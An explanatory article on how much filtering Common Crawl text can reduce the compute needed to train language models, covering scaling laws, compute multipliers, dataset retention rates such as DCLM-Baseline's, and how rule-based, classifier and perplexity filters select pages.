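# The ceiling on efficiency gains from filtering web text

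## What does a ceiling on filtering gains mean?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most of its training text goes into pretraining, the stage in which a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets slightly better at predicting the next token in a long stream of documents. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, and a large run uses trillions of them. Most open pretraining datasets take their tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One much-studied extract, DCLM-Pool, contains the text of the whole archive from before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens.

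A model learns little from a lot of that text, such as forum boilerplate or repeated copies of the same page. Dataset builders therefore filter the pool, the fixed body of crawled text from which they choose. A filter may be a simple rule, such as discarding any page with fewer than two instances of words like "the", "of" and "with". It may also be a trained classifier that scores every page and drops those below a threshold. Strict filters keep only a few percent of the pool.

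A model trained on well-chosen web pages needs less computation to reach a given ability than one trained on pages chosen at random. The ceiling on filtering gains is the largest reduction in computation possible from choosing pages alone, without adding new text to the pool. Estimating it requires a way to measure ability and a way to count computation.

### Loss, learning curves and the cost of a run

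Developers track pretraining with a quantity called the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions. A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 at that position. With a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, a model that gives every token equal probability has a loss of about 10.8.

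A learning curve plots loss, or a test score, against training tokens or computation. These curves are regular enough for researchers to fit formulas to them, which go by the name of scaling laws. The version in widest use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

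Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated by fitting. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for a limited amount of training text. Both penalties shrink slowly as N and D grow. If β were 0.3, for example, doubling the tokens would cut the data penalty by only about a fifth.

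Researchers count computation in floating point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. The usual estimate for a training run is

C = 6ND

and the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, derives the six as follows. To process a token, the model multiplies its activations by each parameter and adds up the results, which costs two operations per parameter. Training then runs backwards through the network to work out how to change it, and this takes two further matrix products of the same size, hence four more operations. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore costs 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. For a model 4,096 units wide on passages of 4,096 tokens, that adds about an eighth. The error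 matters little in a comparison of two similar runs, because most of it cancels in the ratio.

A fixed compute budget C can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the scaling law makes the loss depend on N alone, and the N that gives the lowest loss is the compute-optimal size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so with four times the computation, both should roughly double. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same amount of computation.

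The rule of thumb from that work is 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model for much longer than the rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards.

### The compute multiplier

If the model trained at each compute budget is compute-optimal, each dataset has one curve of score against computation. The compute multiplier is the ratio between the amounts of computation at which two such curves reach the same score. For example, if models reach 60 percent on a test at 10²¹ FLOP when trained on the whole pool, and at 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP when trained on a filtered selection from it, the filter's multiplier at that score is 10²¹ divided by 4 × 10²⁰, or 2.5.

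In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, expresses efficiency gains as money saved. In his example, a multiplier of 2 cuts the cost of reaching a given coding score from $10 million to $5 million. Because learning curves flatten, a gain of a point or two in score can correspond to a large saving in computation.

In practice, researchers use fitted curves, because two separate runs rarely land on exactly the same score. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a team that selected web pages by their similarity to test questions trained 53 models on each dataset, from 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and from 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. The calculation then went in five steps:

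1. Predict the compute-optimal score at every budget, for both datasets.
2. Cut the range of scores into narrow bins.
3. Find the average computation that each dataset needs in each bin.
4. Divide the baseline's figure by the filtered dataset's figure, in every bin that both curves cover.
5. Average the ratios.

Averaging the ratio over the overlapping scores gives a stable number, but it hides any tendency of the ratio to shrink as scores rise. It also leaves out any score that only one of the datasets can reach.

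Usage of the term also varies. James Betker's blog post *Compute Multipliers* (2023) reserves it for discoveries that improve efficiency "across all model scales", so a filter whose advantage fades in larger runs would not qualify. Later work on data selection, including *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), uses it more loosely to mean a ratio of compute at equal performance, which suits filtering. In either sense, the multiplier covers only the training run, not the compute used to score billions of pages or to run the experiments that produced the filter.

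### Why training loss cannot compare datasets

The invented example used a test score because training loss would give the wrong answer. Training loss measures how well a model predicts the kind of text it trained on, and some text is easier to predict. A dataset of one privacy notice copied a million times would drive the loss close to zero and teach the model almost nothing. Each dataset has its own E in the scaling law, so a lower loss curve may only mean that the text is easier to predict.

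The comparison needs a test outside both datasets, such as every model's loss on the same fixed texts. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) average the loss over ordinary English web pages, a collection of educational web pages, and a set of synthetic texts. This gives smooth curves, and the test is hardly biased against filters, since the educational pages were themselves selected for their educational content.

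The more common option is benchmark accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a standard test. Accuracy is closer to what developers care about, but it is noisier. For the five-step calculation, researchers trained ten copies of one model on the same data and found that scores on single benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.3 points. They first fitted the scaling law to how well models predict the text of the correct answers, then fitted an S-shaped curve from that quantity to accuracy. This failed at first for MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, because scores moved irregularly when models had to pick a letter. The researchers had to use the probability of each answer's full text instead.

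The measured gain from filtering can also depend on the benchmark. When the same team picked pages to resemble ten benchmarks, a model of about 7 billion parameters averaged 66.5 percent on those ten, compared with 63.3 percent for a model trained without that selection. On 39 other benchmarks, both models averaged 44.2 percent. A ceiling on filtering gains therefore means little unless we know which benchmarks were used to measure it.

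### The largest saving and the best reachable result

Even with the test settled, "ceiling" could refer to two different limits.

Suppose a developer has a budget of C FLOP for a training run. Of all possible selections from the pool, one would give the highest score at that budget. Used without qualification, "ceiling" means the computation needed to match that score with the whole pool, divided by C. This ratio is the largest saving that selection can give at that budget. It is never below 1, because keeping every page is also a selection, but the multiplier of a particular filter can be. The number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the size of the pool, so no one can find the best selection by trying them all. Measured multipliers are therefore lower bounds on the ceiling.

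The other limit ignores cost. Mohri and colleagues define the value of a dataset S as

L*(S) = the lowest loss attainable over all model sizes N and all token counts D

with the loss taken on outside texts. D may exceed the number of tokens in S, in which case training goes over the same text again. Each full pass is an epoch. Under this definition computation is free, and all that counts is how good a model the text can produce in the end.

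A filter can win on the saving and lose on the best reachable result. The table extends the invented example to higher scores.

| Score | Computation with the filter | Computation with the whole pool | Filter's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 2.5 |
| 65% | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.5 |
| 70% | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP | 9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.6 |
| 72% | out of reach | 2 × 10²² FLOP | none |

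This filter is worth using with 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute, but not with 10²². The filtered curve flattens because a strict filter leaves little text. Once the model has trained on all of it, further training only repeats tokens, which helps less than training on fresh ones. The five-step average for these curves would be about 1.5, with the last row missing.

Mohri and colleagues observed a crossing of this kind in real models. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool and made five filtered versions of it, using filters that ranged from a loose check for common English words to a strict quality classifier. They then trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version and on the raw sample, for progressively longer runs. The smallest model did better on the mildly filtered versions than on the raw sample, however long it trained. For models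 with 330 million parameters or more, the raw sample eventually beat all five filtered versions. When the datasets were compared by the best loss reached at each level of computation, the raw sample went from worst to best as computation increased.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which could be too few for a fair test. The researchers repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of similarly filtered text, and the raw sample still did better once the model and the training run were large enough.

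That result matters more for very large future budgets than for current practice. From experiments on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the full 240-trillion-token pool would overtake RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered version of it, at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They cite an estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 2,000 times less. The extrapolation spans a factor of 24,000 in pool size, so the threshold could be well off. The trend matters more than the exact threshold, because if the whole pool eventually beats every selection from it, the ceiling must fall to 1 as budgets grow.

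Small experiments can miss this decline. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* calculates its multipliers on the assumption that fresh filtered text never runs out. But the top tenth of one of its two pools contains 630 billion tokens, while production models train on 15 trillion or more.

### What stays fixed

The ceiling assumes a fixed crawl and fixed text extraction, so only the choice of pages varies. "Unfiltered" means different things in different studies. For Mohri and colleagues it means the raw pool. In the 2025 study it means a pool of 24 trillion tokens that had already been through RefinedWeb's cleaning rules, so the study's multipliers leave out whatever those rules gained. Multipliers at the same score can be multiplied together, so if cleaning gave 2 and a classifier on top gave 3, the two together would give 6. The product has no clear meaning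 when the multipliers come from different scores or different tests.

The ceiling does not apply to methods that change the material or the kind of training. Developers can add newer crawls or books, pay people to write new text, or use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for successful outputs. The ceiling also does not apply to rewriting web pages with a language model, though this is easy to confuse with selection because some well-known "filtered" datasets contain rewritten text. Nemotron-CC, the study's other pool, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are machine rewrites of crawled pages. With no selection, a model trained on all of Nemotron-CC averaged 59.5 percent on the ten benchmarks, compared with 56.0 percent for a model trained on the 24-trillion-token pool. A model trained on only Nemotron-CC's original pages averaged 55.6 percent, so the lead came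 from the rewrites.

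## How much web text survives strict filters?

DCLM-Baseline, a strict filter that later studies often use for comparison, keeps 3.8 trillion of DCLM-Pool's 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent. Other figures for the same filter range from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, and the share falls to about 0.4 percent without repeated pages. These figures differ because researchers counted different things. The differences matter for the ceiling because the amount of surviving text limits how large a training run a strict filter can supply.

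### The size of the pool

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DCLM-Pool, a set of 200 billion documents that takes up 370 terabytes when compressed. The average document is 1,200 tokens long, as counted by the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) from GPT-NeoX, an open language model. The count depends partly on which tokenizer is used.

In spring 2026, Common Crawl reported that its archive had grown to more than 300 billion pages, 50% more than DCLM-Pool contains. The fifteen crawls it announced between August 2025 and October 2026 each captured 2.0 to 2.6 billion pages, about 33 billion in all.

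Those counts overstate the new text. Common Crawl sorts its captures into new addresses, revisits to addresses from earlier crawls, and duplicates within one crawl. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), only 479 million of that month's 2.10 billion pages, or 23 percent, came from new addresses. The share was 31 percent in Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). At those rates, the fifteen crawls added 8 to 10 billion pages from new addresses. At 1,200 tokens per page, that is 9 to 12 trillion tokens before any filtering, only 4 or 5 percent of DCLM-Pool. The estimate could be too low, because revisited pages may contain new text, or too high, because new addresses may contain old text.

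### Usable text on the whole web

Common Crawl covers only part of the web. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the total in *Will we run out of data?*, and other researchers now cite the figures from its 2024 revision. Mohri and colleagues relied on that revision in 2026 when they put the available stock at 200 to 500 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. They multiplied this by 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, an average from Common Crawl, and divided by 4 bytes per token. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. They also treated each input as a range and simulated the result, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages.

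One estimate puts Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens, well below the 240 trillion in DCLM-Pool. At the average page length used in that estimate, 130 trillion tokens would fill only about 74 billion pages, although the same source says Common Crawl holds over 250 billion. The 130 trillion figure probably counts each distinct page once, whereas DCLM-Pool includes repeated captures.

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated that everything people have written online, including posts on closed platforms and private messages, totals 3,100 trillion tokens. Little of the text from closed platforms and private messages is likely to be used for training. They note that using private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, and they expect social media text to be of lower quality than ordinary web pages.

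One estimate, made with 95 percent confidence, is that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. Applied to the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web, that leaves 51 to 204 trillion. The evidence for this range is thin and consists of two results. Marion and colleagues cut a Common Crawl sample to 20 percent of its original size with standard cleaning, then got the best model by discarding half of the remainder, leaving 10 percent of the sample. RefinedWeb's filters reduced its web text by about 30 percent, leaving 70 percent, which is well outside the range.

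The paper's headline figure, an "effective stock" of about 400 trillion tokens, is larger because it also counts the value of repeated training on the same text, measured as the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repetition could multiply the stock by up to five, so the 400 trillion are not all distinct tokens of good text.

### Following the pool through the filters

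Mohri and colleagues measured the losses at each stage on their 670-million-token sample. They first applied three simple rules one at a time:

- A filter that keeps only pages that a classifier scores as English left 28.2 percent of the tokens.
- A filter that drops pages with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases left 45.3 percent.
- The stop-word filter, which requires at least two common English words, left 50.4 percent.

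If pages failed these rules independently, applying all three would leave about 6 percent. The full set of RefinedWeb rules, which includes these three and several more, left 13 percent, so many pages that fail one rule also fail another. Adding deduplication and the DCLM-Baseline quality classifier reduced the share to 2.1 percent.

Li and colleagues reported results for the same pipeline as shares of all documents in the pool. The percentages in their diagram imply that 19.9 percent of documents remained after the rules, 13.7 percent after deduplication and 1.4 percent after the classifier.

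| Stage | Tokens left in the small sample | Documents left in the whole pool | Tokens left in the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 100% | 100% | 240 trillion |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 19.9% | not given |
| Deduplication | not given | 13.7% | 24 trillion (10%) |
| Quality classifier | 2.1% | 1.4% | 3.8 trillion (1.6%) |

The 24 trillion is the size of the cleaned pool in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*.

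The percentage kept depends on whether one counts tokens or documents, because pages vary in length. Pages that pass the rules are shorter than average, so the 19.9 percent of documents that pass hold only about 13 percent of the tokens. The classifier tends to keep longer pages, so the tenth of remaining documents it keeps hold about 16 percent of the remaining tokens. These figures imply an average of nearly 1,400 tokens per page in DCLM-Baseline, compared with fewer than 900 for pages that have passed only the rules and deduplication.

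Deduplication explains most of the remaining difference. Mohri and colleagues note that duplicates are much rarer in a small sample than in all of Common Crawl. Their sample contains about one page in 360,000, so even if a page has a thousand copies in the full pool, the chance that two of them land in the sample is about four in a million. Deduplication therefore removes almost nothing from the sample, but in the whole pool it removed 31 percent of the documents that had passed the rules. Cutting Mohri and colleagues' 13 percent by the same proportion gives 9 percent, close to the 10 percent that the whole pool retained, and cutting their 2.1 percent gives 1.4, close to the actual 1.6.

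Even the released 3.8 trillion tokens contain many copies. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within separate portions of the corpus, called shards, so copies in different shards survived. They put the dataset at about 2 trillion tokens without exact duplicates, and about 1 trillion without near-duplicates as well. One trillion tokens is 0.4 percent of DCLM-Pool, but this understates the share of distinct text that survived, because the pool also contains many copies. One trillion would be about 0.8 percent of the 130 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for Common Crawl.

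### The last cut is a choice

The classifier scores every page, and the researchers choose the cut-off. Li and colleagues compared keeping the top 10, 15 and 20 percent of documents, and chose 10 percent because models trained on that share had the best average score. The models in this comparison had about 7 billion parameters and were trained on 138 billion tokens, a small run by the standards of commercial developers.

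The design of the DCLM benchmark also favours strict filters. Contestants receive a random part of DCLM-Pool, filter it, and train a model of fixed size on the result. At every scale, the pool contains about 57 times as many tokens as the training run needs (7.85 trillion for the 138-billion-token run). Strictness therefore carries no penalty until a filter keeps less than about 1.8 percent of the text, at which point the run has to repeat data.

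A production run on 15 trillion distinct tokens would need 6 percent of DCLM-Pool, roughly four times what DCLM-Baseline retains even with its duplicates. DCLM-Baseline's 1.6 percent reflects which pages helped most in small runs, and does not show that the other 98.4 percent are useless.

### English and everything else

Much of the loss comes from filtering by language rather than quality. In Mohri and colleagues' sample, the English filter alone removed 71.8 percent of tokens, equivalent to 172 trillion tokens in the full pool. Developers of English-only models may want this text removed, but developers of multilingual models would want to keep the good part of it.

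The reduction from 100 to 2.1 percent splits into three factors. The English filter shrinks the text by a factor of 3.5, and the other RefinedWeb rules shrink what remains by a factor of 2.2. The classifier, together with the little deduplication possible in a sample, shrinks it by a further factor of 6.2. DCLM-Baseline keeps 7.4 percent of the English tokens.

Not everything that fails the English filter is good text in another language. At least 22 percent of the sample's tokens come from pages that fail the filter even though they contain two common English words. Some of these are probably mixed-language pages, product lists or fragments too short for a classifier to judge. Token counts may also overstate the amount of foreign text, because a tokenizer built mainly for English tends to split text in other languages into more tokens.

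If non-English text passed the remaining filters at the same rate as English, the pool would yield about 13 trillion strictly filtered tokens in other languages, compared with 5 trillion in English. The 13 trillion figure is probably too high. The blog Educating Silicon estimates that Common Crawl holds about 18 trillion tokens of high-quality non-English text, against 15 trillion in FineWeb, a large English dataset. By this one author's rough calculation, restricting a dataset to English roughly halves the usable text.

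The ceiling also depends on the language of the test. A model trained on the raw pool uses most of its training computation on text that helps little with an English test, so a filter can get a large multiplier just by removing non-English pages. That part of the saving would shrink or vanish on a multilingual test.

### Open datasets compared

Li and colleagues list the sizes of the main open datasets, which differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Few of them started from a pool with a published token count, so the last column of the table gives each dataset's size as a share of DCLM-Pool's 240 trillion tokens. This share is a retention rate only for the three datasets built from DCLM-Pool.

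| Dataset | Source | Tokens kept | Share of immediate source | Size relative to DCLM-Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | One monthly crawl | 160 billion | not given | 0.07% |
| RefinedWeb, full version | Common Crawl | 5 trillion | not given | 2.1% |
| RefinedWeb, public part | Full RefinedWeb | 600 billion | 12% | 0.25% |
| FineWeb | Common Crawl | 15 trillion | not given | 6.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb | 1.3 trillion | 9% | 0.5% |
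| RefinedWeb rules on DCLM-Pool | DCLM-Pool | 24 trillion | 10% | 10% |
| DCLM-Baseline | The 24 trillion above | 3.8 trillion | 16% | 1.6% |
| Benchmark-matched selection (2025) | The 24 trillion above | 2.4 trillion | 10% | 1.0% |
| Nemotron-CC, original pages only | Common Crawl | 4.4 trillion | not given | 1.8% |

C4 looks small partly because it covers a single month. The public part of RefinedWeb is an extract from a larger dataset, so its 12 percent does not reflect a stricter filter. FineWeb-Edu keeps the 9 percent of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, which is close to the tenth of documents that DCLM-Baseline's classifier keeps.

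Datasets with fairly light filters also vary widely in size. The RefinedWeb rules leave 24 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool, whereas Nemotron-CC, an English dataset from Nvidia, has 4.4 trillion tokens of original pages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes the two datasets' preprocessing as only slightly different, except that Nemotron-CC's builders removed near-duplicates across the entire dataset, so much of the gap is probably repeated text. The table omits Nemotron-CC's high-quality part because it mixes the best pages with machine rewrites of them, so its size can't be used to calculate a retention rate.

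Some recent releases provide scores instead of a filtered dataset. In 2025, Common Crawl added quality and subject labels from IBM's GneissWeb project to its archive, so each developer can choose a cut-off. The share of text kept depends on the developer and the training run.

### How large a run the surviving text can supply

With 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal model trained once on D tokens has D/20 parameters. Substituting this into C = 6ND gives

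C = 0.3 D²

so ten times as much text supplies a run a hundred times as large. DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are enough for one pass by a model with 190 billion parameters, at a cost of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Without near-duplicates, the remaining trillion tokens supply only 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The 24 trillion tokens left by the RefinedWeb rules would last until about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Those limits are below the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest pretraining runs. By the same rule, a run of that size would need about 41 trillion tokens, or 17 percent of DCLM-Pool. Even the RefinedWeb rules leave only 10 percent, so a developer relying on the pool's English text would have to loosen the filters or repeat text.

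## How do filters choose documents?

Filters differ in what they measure about a document and in how much compute they use. Dataset builders run the ones that use the least compute first, so that the others have less text to process.

### Rules and deduplication

Hand-written rules measure things that a short program can count. The RefinedWeb rules that Li and colleagues reproduced for DCLM-Baseline check features such as page length, average word length, the number of ellipses, repetition and the web address. These rules ignore meaning, so a fluent page of nonsense passes. The English filter instead uses a small trained classifier.

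Small choices in a rule can affect the result. *FLUX* (2026), which presents a faster filtering pipeline, compares two ways of detecting language. Scoring each page as a whole kept more text and produced better models than a stricter line-by-line method, which dropped useful English pages that contained short passages in other languages.

Rules run on ordinary processors rather than the graphics processors (GPUs) that train models. In the same paper's timings, the filtering stage took 296 processor-hours per terabyte for DCLM, 301 for FineWeb and 47 for FLUX. At 4 bytes per token, DCLM-Pool is about 960 terabytes of uncompressed text. If the timings also refer to uncompressed text, DCLM's filters would need about 285,000 processor-hours for the whole pool, which is about a year on one 32-processor machine or nine hours on 1,000 such machines.

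Deduplication compares pages with one another. To remove exact copies, a program reduces each page to a short fingerprint and drops any page whose fingerprint matches an earlier one. A common method for finding near-copies is MinHash, which cuts each page into overlapping runs of a few words, turns each run into a number with a scrambling function, and keeps the smallest number. If two pages have 80 percent of their combined runs in common, the chance that their smallest numbers match is 80 percent. The share of matches across many scrambling functions therefore estimates the overlap without a word-by-word comparison.

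Li and colleagues also tried a Bloom filter, a compact in-memory table that records, with rare errors, which pieces of text have already appeared. Models trained on the two versions of the data scored within 0.2 points of each other. The researchers chose the Bloom filter for DCLM-Baseline because it handles more than 10 terabytes of text better.

### Classifiers trained on good examples

DCLM-Baseline's last filter is a classifier made with fastText, an open-source program that sorts text into categories. It works in four steps:

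1. The researchers collect about 200,000 examples of good text and about 200,000 random pages from RefinedWeb.
2. fastText assigns a list of numbers to each word and each pair of neighbouring words, and averages the lists over each document.
3. It adjusts the numbers until the averages separate the good examples from the random pages as well as possible.
4. The finished classifier scores every page by its resemblance to the good examples, and the researchers keep the top tenth.

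Word order counts only within pairs, which makes the classifier crude but very fast.

The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written answers to instructions, and r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these examples are mostly questions and answers rather than encyclopaedic or book-style prose.

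The choice of good examples made a large difference. Li and colleagues score models on CORE, an average over 22 tasks that runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers. In runs with about 7 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, a classifier trained on the OpenHermes and ELI5 examples led to a score of 41.0. Using Wikipedia as the good examples gave 35.7, and using OpenWebText2, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to, gave 34.7. A mix of Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, modelled on the recipe for GPT-3, gave 37.5. A model trained on the original RefinedWeb, which uses no quality classifier, scored 36.9, so a classifier with poorly chosen examples can be worse than none. The threshold mattered less, as keeping the top 20 percent of documents instead of the top 10 lowered the score by 2.3 points.

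### Grades and perplexity from a language model

Another approach is to ask a capable language model to grade pages. Grading trillions of tokens this way would be very expensive, so FineWeb-Edu used a model to grade only a sample, from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a small classifier to predict the grade and ran that on all of FineWeb. Training a small model to imitate a large one is called distillation.

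Later developers reuse the same scale. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model whose developers ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on text that had already passed DCLM's classifier. They required a grade above 2.75 in the first stage of training and above 3.2 in the second. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used a similar score, tightening the cutoff from the top 50 percent of text to the top 35 percent late in training. They also used a simple noise classifier throughout and a topic filter that favoured subjects such as science. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) lists classifiers of the DCLM kind for 20 languages.

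Perplexity filters score a page by how well a language model predicts its text, instead of having the model rate the page. The perplexity of a text is e raised to the power of the model's average loss per token. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Li and colleagues used a model with 154 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, books and academic papers, and kept the pages with the lowest perplexity. This assumes that a model trained on edited prose will predict good web text well. But repetitive junk is also predictable, so some researchers drop the pages with the lowest perplexity as well as those with the highest.

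Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, measured the GPU time needed for perplexity filtering on about 6 billion tokens. Training the small reference model took 160 GPU-hours and scoring the text took another 56. At that rate, scoring 24 trillion tokens would take over 200,000 GPU-hours on the modest graphics cards they used.

### How much the choice of filter matters

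Li and colleagues compared seven filters on text that had already passed the RefinedWeb rules, at a scale they call 1B-1x (1.4 billion parameters and 28.8 billion training tokens). The EXTENDED column shows the average score across all 53 of their tasks, including the 22 in CORE.

| Filter | What it scores | CORE | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb rules only | Countable features of the page | 27.5 | 14.6 |
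| PageRank, top 20% | How heavily other pages link to the page | 26.1 | 12.9 |
| SemDedup | Similarity in meaning to other pages | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| Classifier on BGE features | Resemblance to good examples, based on a neural network's numerical summary of the page | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| AskLLM | A language model's answer on whether the page is helpful | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Perplexity | Predictability under a small model | 29.0 | 15.0 |
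| Top-k average logits | A small model's confidence in its few best guesses | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| fastText | Resemblance to OpenHermes and ELI5, based on words and word pairs | 30.2 | 15.4 |

Three of the seven filters did worse than the rules alone, and the simplest, a fastText classifier, did best. RefinedWeb models scored 27.5 at this scale and 36.9 in the 7-billion-parameter runs, which use 24 times the computation, so each doubling of computation adds roughly 2 points. At that rate, the fastText filter's 2.7-point lead over the rules is equivalent to about 2.5 times the computation, and its 1-point lead over the next-best filter to about 1.4 times. In the 7-billion-parameter runs it led by 4.1 points, equivalent to about 4 times the computation, but that comparison was with the original RefinedWeb, not Li and colleagues' reproduction of it.

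Choosing a good filter over a bad one therefore matters much more than choosing among the better ones. The smaller differences are also uncertain, because the team could not sufficiently explore how much scores vary when the same training run is repeated. On the EXTENDED average, the gain for fastText is smaller, at 0.8 points, and AskLLM scores below the rules.

Comparisons between finished datasets can exaggerate the role of the classifier. Li and colleagues trained a model on FineWeb-Edu that scored 38.7 on CORE, against 44.1 for one trained on the same number of tokens from DCLM-Baseline, but the two datasets also differ in their crawls and cleaning. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) applies both kinds of classifier to the same FineWeb text, and there the DCLM classifier did only slightly better. In a model with 1.5 billion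 parameters, it gave a gain of 2.0 percent over unselected FineWeb, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave 1.4 percent. In a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the gains were 1.5 and 0.5 percent.

### Cheaper filters

Seo and colleagues measure how common each token is in the corpus, then compute the average and spread of these frequencies in each document. Ordinary prose mixes common words such as "the" and "is" with rarer content words in fairly stable proportions, so documents far from the median are usually lists, symbols or broken text. Filtering 6 billion tokens this way took 15 minutes without a GPU, compared with 216 GPU-hours using a perplexity model.

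Models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 9.20 on 20 benchmarks when trained on text chosen by the word-count filter, against 8.22 for perplexity, 7.09 for fastText and 5.78 without filtering. On this scale 0 is again random guessing and 100 is perfect, so all of these models were very weak. They had trained for only about 6 billion tokens. Perplexity also beat fastText here, the reverse of Li and colleagues' result, but fastText beat perplexity in a model with 137 million parameters. These results show that a filter that needs very little computation can remove obvious noise, but they are weak evidence about larger runs.

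*TBDFiltering* (2026) aims to reduce the number of pages that a large model has to grade. In tests using models of Google's Gemma 3 design, trained on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets, the models did better on eight common tasks with the filtered text than with a random selection. The method also beat FineWeb-Edu's, but the paper calls that comparison inconclusive because the two filters used different models to grade pages.

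### What a quality classifier measures

The usual justification for these classifiers is that they find web pages similar to the good examples, which are too scarce to train on alone. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference. They trained a classifier on each of five sets of good examples and used it to rank documents in RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller shares of the dataset, keeping the highest-ranked documents each time.

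Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose as the slices became stricter. The exception was a set of mathematical pages, for which the strictest slices did worse, probably because they had become too specialised. For four of the five sets of good examples, the models' loss in predicting those examples fell at first and then rose again with stricter slices. For two of the sets, the strictest slices gave a higher loss than no filtering. For the fifth set, ARC-Easy itself, accuracy and loss improved together.

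The explanation lies in the score. An ideal classifier that sees equal numbers of good examples and web pages gives document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of the document among the good examples and in the web pool. Only the ratio of the two matters. Take a page that is equally probable in both, with a score of 0.5. A second page might be 5 times less probable among the good examples and 100 times less probable on the web. Its ratio is 20 and its score 0.95, so the classifier ranks it higher, although it is less typical of the good examples. The top of the ranking therefore contains pages that are unlike ordinary web text, and these need not be the pages most like the good examples.

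Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile, one set of good examples, into ten groups by the classifier's score. As the filter became stricter, models kept improving at predicting the highest-scoring group and became much worse at predicting the lowest, so the classifier was in effect favoring some good examples over others. The highest-scoring group was also the closest to ARC-Easy. Further training on that group raised a larger model's ARC-Easy accuracy, but the same amount of training on the whole set did not.

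The researchers also compared training on the documents a filter selects with training on the filter's own good examples. There are usually too few good examples to train a model on, so they used a classifier based on OpenOrca, a set of machine-written answers, to pick the top 20 percent of the web pool as a high-quality set. A second classifier, trained with this set as its good examples, then picked the top 1 percent of the pool. A model trained on that 1 percent reached 53.8 percent accuracy, against 50.1 percent for one trained on the high-quality set. The high-quality set was itself loosely filtered web text, so the experiment doesn't show that filtered web text beats text that people have carefully written or edited.

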